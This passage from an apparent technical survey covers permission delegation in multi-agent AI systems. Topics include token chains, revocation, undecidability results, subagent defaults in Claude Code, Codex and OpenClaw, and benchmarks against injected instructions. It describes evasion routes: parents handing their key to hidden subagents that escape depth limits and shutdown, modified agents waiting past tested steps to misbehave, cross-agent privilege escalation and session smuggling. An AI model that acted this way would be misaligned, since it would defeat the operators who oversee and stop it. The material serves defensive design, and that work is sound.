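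One solution is to list every case number in the parent's token. The comparison is then exact, but the list omits cases opened later and soon becomes too long. Ten thousand ten-character case numbers take up 100,000 bytes, but the recommended maximum for a token is 65,536. The tokens also aren't encrypted, so anyone who sees the chain can read the list.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that fixed token contents work poorly for agents, because agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. Their framework stores relations such as "case 123 belongs to support records" as links in a graph and follows those links when a request arrives. This handles new and moved cases, and it seems better where records change often. However, the enforcement point needs an up-to-date copy of the graph, and anyone who can edit the links can widen a grant without changing a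 token.

### Revoking a grant

At minute 10 the employee decides to stop the research. Niyikiza's base design has no way to revoke an individual token, so the researcher can continue until minute 25. At two pages a second, it could fetch another 1,800 pages.

A short lease, meaning a token that soon expires unless someone renews it, reduces the delay. With a one-minute lease, the researcher could fetch at most 120 more pages. The March version suggests that the final token in a chain should last only as long as one tool call is likely to take.

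Agents create tokens without contacting the server, so the employee's agent could keep issuing fresh one-minute tokens to the researcher until its own token expired at minute 60. Short leases further down the chain therefore don't help if the employee stops trusting that agent. The server has to keep the root's lease short. No token outlives its parent, so every agent below the root loses access no later than the root does. But each token contains a hash of its parent, so renewing the root's token requires replacing every token below it.

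The alternative is to send revocation messages. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another draft, proposes revocation that spreads down the chain in real time. Niyikiza outlines a similar extension, in which enforcement points would refuse a revoked token and everything derived from it but still accept the agent's unrelated tokens.

If L is the time left on the lease, d the delay before the message reaches the enforcement point, and r the number of actions the subagent takes per second, the number of further actions is at most

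r · min(L, d).

With 15 minutes left and a five-second delay, the researcher could fetch ten more pages. If the message never arrived, the limit would return to 1,800. Khan and Syed's default is to refuse requests when information is missing. Security information counts as missing once it passes a certain age, so the default also covers lost messages. An attacker who blocks updates can then gain only the time until the information reaches that age, though an ordinary network failure also stops legitimate work.

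Counting actions can understate the damage, because one email may be enough to leak a customer's details. Khan and Syed's guarantees exclude actions that finished before word of a problem reached the system, and they don't assume that actions already under way can be interrupted. A reasonable compromise is to rely on expiry for harmless reads and require an up-to-date revocation check before any irreversible action. The enforcement point already has to keep records of those actions to prevent repeats.

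### What a program can decide in advance

A designer can't learn from checking requests as they arrive whether a future sequence of permitted steps could give a subagent a right it should never have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can answer this question for every access-control system.

A system can be modelled as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and rights in the cells. A fixed set of commands changes the table. One command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it, and others can add rows and columns. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

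The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer program. Rows represent the cells of a Turing machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on it, and each command carries out one step of the machine. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

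The construction needs new rows to provide unlimited tape. If the number of rows and columns is fixed, a program can in principle examine every possible table, although even ten agents, ten resources and three rights allow 2³⁰⁰ of them. If agents can create unlimited subagents, the table can grow without limit, and a program can no longer examine every possibility.

The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder also published in 1976, allows new agents but restricts how rights move. Agents are points in a graph and rights are arrows between them. An agent with a "take" right over another can copy that agent's rights, and an agent with a "grant" right can give the other any of its own. When every point is an active agent, x can obtain a right over y exactly when:

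- some agent already has that right over y; and
- that agent is x itself, or a path of take and grant arrows connects it to x, whichever way the arrows point.

A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. The condition for graphs that include passive resources is more complicated but just as quick to check.

The quick answer is cautious because it assumes, as the worst-case bound in the object-capability model does, that all the agents on the path cooperate. Under that assumption, a subagent could obtain anything held by a parent that can grant it rights.

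Token chains are simpler still to check. If every permission comes through them, induction along the chain is enough to show that authority never increases, and no search is needed. This is a good reason to prefer the never-increasing rule to an elaborate set of role rules. If the system also grants permissions through roles or other conditional commands, a designer has to analyse those commands too, and the 1976 result shows that no method works for all of them.

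Checking permissions is not enough, because an attacker could also change how an agent behaves, even by overwriting the safety values that Nayebi's subagents inherit. Nayebi therefore asked whether a program can tell if a modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. No program can do this for every agent, and the proof resembles the one for access control. For any program P, one can build an agent that only runs P and then takes one forbidden action if P stops. Deciding whether this agent is safe means deciding whether P stops. Nayebi also proves that the question remains undecidable when the checker can use existing oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

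The decidable case is limited to a fixed number of steps. Nayebi's Proposition 5 states that a randomised program can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is zero, without exposing private data such as the model's weights. The claim of efficiency looks too strong for arbitrary agents. An agent could guess the answer to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess was right. An efficient test for a probability of exactly zero would then reveal whether the puzzle had a solution, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for all such puzzles.

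Tests can more realistically put an upper bound on how often violations occur. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a violation, we can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 0.3% of runs, provided the tested runs resemble real use. This bound doesn't cover behavior after step H, the last step tested, so a modified agent could pass by waiting until after that step to commit a violation.

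Expiring access limits how much the tests must cover. A research agent that takes two actions a second and loses all access after 20 minutes can take at most 2,400 actions, so the tests need to cover no more than that, as long as nothing it started continues afterwards. They would still need a model of the agent's environment, which includes websites that other people control. Enforcement also makes some predictions about behaviour unnecessary, such as whether an agent would disable an off switch it cannot reach. Whether an agent would lie still has to be predicted, because any agent that can send a message is able to lie.

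### Evidence that tokens cannot provide

A valid chain shows that each grant was no wider than the last, but not that any of them was wise. A hijacked parent could limit its price researcher to a single page that the attacker controls, and the grant would pass every check. The enforcement point also doesn't count calls. A token could cap each payment at $20, but the agent could make the payment repeatedly unless the system also enforced a limit on total spending.

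Agents outside the registry are harder to detect. A parent can start a script as a subagent and give it the parent's own private key instead of creating a new token for it. The enforcement point then treats the two as one agent. The hidden subagent can't exceed the parent's permissions at guarded tools, but it avoids the depth limit, and a shutdown controller has no record of it.

A sandbox can prevent the simplest kind of hidden agent, one that runs as a new process, by blocking new processes or capping their number. But one process can run several agents, because an agent is largely a series of calls to a model. Model usage records can help detect these. If the registry lists two agents but the records contain three separate conversations, someone should find out what the third is. Network logs can reveal calls to an outside model provider, and the enforcement point's logs may show one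 key signing requests from two machines. A key held in a separate signing program is harder to share, though the parent could still have that program sign requests for the hidden agent.

None of these checks work for an agent on a machine the company doesn't monitor. The most reliable control is to block all network access except through the enforcement point, so that a parent can reach such an agent only if a permitted tool provides a route.

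One agent can influence another through messages without making any token invalid. When the price researcher persuades its parent to email a customer, the enforcement point receives a valid request from an agent that may send mail. Message logs can show that the researcher's summary arrived just before the request, but not that the summary caused it. A more direct test is to run the parent repeatedly in a sandbox, with and without the summary. If the parent emails the customer in most runs with the summary and almost none without it, the researcher has influence over the mail tool that its grant doesn't show. Such tests are too slow to run on every message, so they make most sense for actions that would do serious harm.

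Tokens also don't record ability, because a token identifies a key, and the same key could belong to a weak model or a strong one. Before registering a subagent, the operator can test its model together with the prompt, memory and tools it will have, and compare the results with the parent's. The operator then needs evidence that the tested version is the one running, such as a signed record from the machine that hosts it, and has to repeat the tests when any part changes. A good score shows that the subagent can do a task, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or more attempts might have produced a different result.

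## What current agent systems enforce and how well it works

Three widely used agent products, Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, limit how deep a tree of agents can grow, and by default they pass a parent's restrictions down to its subagents. But Claude Code and Codex let a subagent have tools that its parent lacks, so neither fully enforces the never-increasing rule.

### Defaults in three products

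According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts with the main conversation's tools, minus a few. Ordinary subagents can't ask the user questions, for example. Most of them run in the background with a smaller set of built-in tools, but they can still edit files and run commands. A "fork", which starts with a copy of its parent's conversation, has exactly the same tools as its parent. Whoever defines a subagent can restrict its tools further. For example, the built-in Explore subagent can read files but has no tools for editing them.

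A subagent can also get more than its parent in two ways:

- Its definition can connect it to MCP servers, programs that give agents access to services such as a browser or a code repository, even if the main conversation has no connection to them. Anthropic suggests this as a way to keep long tool descriptions out of the main conversation.
- If the main conversation has to ask the user before it edits a file, the definition can let the subagent edit without asking. A subagent can skip permission prompts altogether only if the main conversation does too.

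These are outside grants because they come from the definition file, not the parent. However, users can ask Claude to write that file, and Claude Code usually picks up changes within seconds. When Claude writes the file, the grant is independent of the agent only if a person reads it. Claude Code connects to servers defined in a project's files only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, and it ignores server definitions in subagents that come with plugins.

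A short tool list can understate what an agent can do if one of the tools starts other agents. Anthropic advises withholding that tool from a code-review agent that should stay read-only, presumably because the agent could otherwise have a subagent change the files.

Authority can also grow during a session. When a background subagent needs permission, the user sees a prompt that names the subagent. If the user grants the permission for the rest of the session, the main conversation gets it too. The subagent still has no more authority than its parent, but only because the parent's authority has grown.

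Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Its main rule for subagents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, is that they inherit their parent's sandbox. By default, that sandbox blocks network access and typically confines the agent to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the user changes the sandbox or approval settings during a session, Codex applies the changes to new subagents even when their definitions have different defaults. A definition can add MCP servers, as in Claude Code. If a subagent needs approval for an action and nobody is available to give it, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

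OpenClaw's subagents inherit their parent's tool policy and sandbox too, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes much deeper trees. The default limits are:

| Product | Generations below the main agent | Agents active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents |
| Codex | 1 | 6 agent threads |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 subagents per parent, plus a global limit |

Without the global limit, OpenClaw's other two defaults would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active subagents. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents it starts in a session, and resuming finished ones can result in more than 20 running at once.

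Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, states that spending has no default limit. If a developer sets one, it covers the main agent and all its subagents. When spending reaches the limit, Claude Code refuses to start more subagents, stops those in the background and ends the run. The final cost can exceed the limit, which suggests that Claude Code counts costs as they arise and, unlike Sharma and Shah's design, doesn't reserve money in advance.

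These limits matter more as models start more subagents without being asked. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. With the standard system prompt, Claude Code therefore tells Opus 5 not to start subagents unless asked, but Anthropic recommends setting limits as well because the instruction "only steers Claude". Codex used to start subagents only when the user asked. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer mode in which Codex may start them without being asked, with the same caps and inherited sandbox.

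Claude Code and Codex both allow a subagent to run on a stronger model than its parent's. In Claude Code, the parent can choose the model when it starts the subagent, although an organisation can restrict the choice and the user can make every subagent use the same model. A subagent can therefore have more power than its parent without any extra tools.

By default, ordinary subagents in Claude Code can't schedule a later wake-up, which should make them easier to stop. But a background subagent can leave a command running after its own turn ends, and members of an "agent team" keep their scheduling tools. An ordinary subagent also doesn't see its parent's conversation, so it learns of any restriction given there only if the parent repeats it. Most subagents load the project's standing instructions, but the Explore subagent doesn't, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule it must follow.

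### What Claude's constitution says about subagents

The limits above work from outside the model. Anthropic also trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), a document about how Claude should behave. The document names three kinds of "principal" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. When Claude directs subagents that are also Claude, it acts as their operator, their user or both.

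The orchestrating Claude should treat a subagent's report as information, even if it contains instructions. If the price researcher's summary includes an instruction to email every customer, the parent should notice the instruction but decide what to do based on what the employee wants. Claude Code supports this by adding a header to each report, which states that any instructions or claims of approval in the report carry no authority from the user.

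The constitution also has a rule that resembles never-increasing authority. Operators can let users change Claude's behaviour in ways that "equal but don't exceed" the operators' own permissions. Askell and colleagues wrote this rule for operators and users, not subagents. Even when an orchestrator acts as an operator, the rule limits what the orchestrator can let a user do but doesn't restrict which tools its subagents may have.

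A similar rule would be useful for delegation chains: no request may carry more trust than its original source. Without it, a request could gain trust as agents pass it down, because operators get slightly more latitude than users by default. Suppose a customer asks an orchestrator for something questionable, and the orchestrator copies the request into a subagent's system prompt, where operators usually give their instructions. The subagent might then give the request more benefit of the doubt than the orchestrator did. To follow the rule, the subagent would need to know where the request came from.

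Claude should also be more careful with instructions that unlock behaviour than with those that ask for more caution. For example, if a message in the user's turn claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply without checking who sent it, because it would follow the same request from a user. Attenuation has the same advantage, since a system can give up a permission without verifying anyone's authority.

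All of this depends on training, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends, so the training is a useful addition to an enforced limit but not a replacement for one.

### Authority that shrinks during a task

In 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design in which an agent's authority can shrink as it works but never grow. The design treats one run of an agent, together with all the work it delegates, as a single task. When the task starts, the system limits its authority to what the approved template for that kind of task, the person who started it and the agent service all allow. The data's owners can restrict that limit further.

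A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes authority during the task. A policy lists protected events, such as reading a confidential record, and the authority the task loses after each one. In the earlier leak example, one subagent could read customer files and another could post to the web. With the ratchet, the whole task could lose the right to post as soon as the first subagent opened a file. The system would withhold the file's contents until every enforcement point had confirmed the change, so the second subagent couldn't post them in the meantime. If any confirmation failed to arrive, the system would not release the contents.

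Lost authority returns only in a newly authorised task. Confidential data can enter that task only if the new task starts with restrictions at least as tight as the old one's, or if someone authorised to do so has declassified the data. Without this condition, an agent could evade the old task's restrictions by passing its notes to a new task.

Let G_t be everything that the agents in a task may do at time t. The ratchet requires

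G_u ⊆ G_t for every u ≥ t.

This condition prevents a task from gaining authority over time, but unlike the never-increasing rule, it doesn't stop a subagent from having more authority than its parent. Every agent in the task stays within the task's original ceiling, even if a sibling passes it extra access.

The ratchet is also stricter than the systems described so far. A user of Claude Code can widen a session's permissions while it runs, and Khan and Syed's policy can restore an agent's access when an agent above it recovers from an attack. Silverlock's design would require a new task for either change.

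The system will sometimes block harmless work. Silverlock predicts this, especially while the policies are still coarse, and proposes using the refusals as evidence for revising the templates of later tasks. A person has to approve each revision, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. The ratchet also doesn't guarantee that the remaining outputs are safe. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. After it reads the protected data, it loses its connections to the processor and to vendor support, but it can still post a summary to the finance team, and that summary could contain something it shouldn't.

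### What the experiments measured

*DelegateGuard* and *Bounded Agents* both test how well enforcement works. The main results are below, each given as the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| *DelegateGuard*: data leaks, scripted agents | 73% | 20% |
| *DelegateGuard*: data leaks, agents running a small open model | 84% | 20% |
| *Bounded Agents*: data theft, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
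| *Bounded Agents*: deleting data and similar damage, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| *Bounded Agents*: unwanted changes, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| *Bounded Agents*: harm from a single action, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

The tests in *DelegateGuard* used five office workflows, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code. The attacker hid instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. With the monitor on, the agents still completed every legitimate task, and each check took one or two microseconds. All the remaining leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read.

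However, a much simpler defence also reduced leaks to 20% in the scripted test without blocking any legitimate work. It used a fixed list of permitted destinations for each workflow and ignored who had delegated what to whom. So most of the improvement doesn't require attenuation. Blocking every message that contained secret data stopped all the leaks, but only 20% of the legitimate tasks succeeded.

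In ten further cases, *DelegateGuard* refused actions that the fixed list allowed. In five, a subagent tried to finish its part of a task the user had cancelled. In the other five, a subagent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The cancelled tasks are the best evidence here for the continuous rule, since the subagents lost their authority when their parent did. But there were only five, and *DelegateGuard* was bound to pass because its rules forbid continuing a cancelled task.

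In another test, adding one unnecessary external destination to the root's grant let 30 of 45 attacks succeed. The monitor still enforced the subset rule, but these attacks could succeed without breaking it. The monitor stopped only the other 15, which came after the user had revoked the grant.

*Bounded Agents* tested its defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to misdirect them. The test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on how easily the model is fooled. The defence stopped all data theft, mainly by banning dangerous pairs of actions. It reduced damage and unwanted changes by checking each action against the user's initial description of the task. Narrowing a subagent's permissions contributed to neither. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the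 defence was weakest against attacks that needed only one permitted action, because it doesn't check details such as the recipient of a payment.

These defences also prevent agents from completing some tasks. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Banking tasks had the largest drop under the stricter setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%, while the completion rate for travel tasks did not fall when the simulated person could approve actions. Excluding model and network time, 99% of the checks took no more than about 0.24 milliseconds.

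*Bounded Agents* tests narrowing in 99 scripted delegation chains with two to eight steps. The system made the expected decision every time, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76. But the scenarios also cover budgets, approvals and forbidden combinations, and they test whether the code follows the design, not how much narrowing helps against real attacks. The AgentDojo results don't show how much narrowing helps either, because Progent, which limits the tools of a single agent, also stopped every attack in a comparison on that benchmark, and its agents completed about as many tasks.

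Khan and Syed work through six decisions by hand but report no experiment. They show, for example, that a subagent can lose the right to write but keep the right to read when an agent above it degrades. For future work, they propose a fair comparison between their system and one that checks only the requesting agent, with both starting from the same grants and facing the same security events.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of attenuation. That would require running the same agents on the same tasks with the same other defences, and varying only the subagents' grants. In one condition, subagents could get more authority than their parents. In another they would get the same authority, and in a third only what the task needed. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the never-increasing rule, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of least authority.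 I expect the second effect to be larger in products whose subagents already inherit their parents' access, but nobody has measured either.

### Two failures reported in 2025

In September 2025, a security researcher reported a cross-agent privilege escalation, in which one coding agent could loosen the restrictions on another on the same computer. The never-increasing rule, as products would normally apply it, would not have prevented this, because neither agent had created the other and so there was no grant from parent to subagent to check.

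The rule would help only if the system treated any change to another agent's settings as a grant of authority. It could then refuse a change that gave the other agent more authority than the agent making the change has. It's simpler to keep agents from changing the files that set permissions, including their own. Claude Code's subagent definitions are such files, which is another reason for a person to review them.

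In November 2025, researchers reported session smuggling, an attack in which a remote agent slips extra instructions into its conversation with an agent that has asked it for help. A rule that authority never increases from agent to subagent would not have prevented this confused-deputy attack, because the agent that follows the instructions uses permissions it already has.

Narrower grants would still have reduced the possible damage. For example, the employee's agent could have left conversations with outside agents to its web-only subagent. The smuggled instructions could then have influenced only the subagent's web use and its report, and any payment or email that followed from the report should need a separate check.
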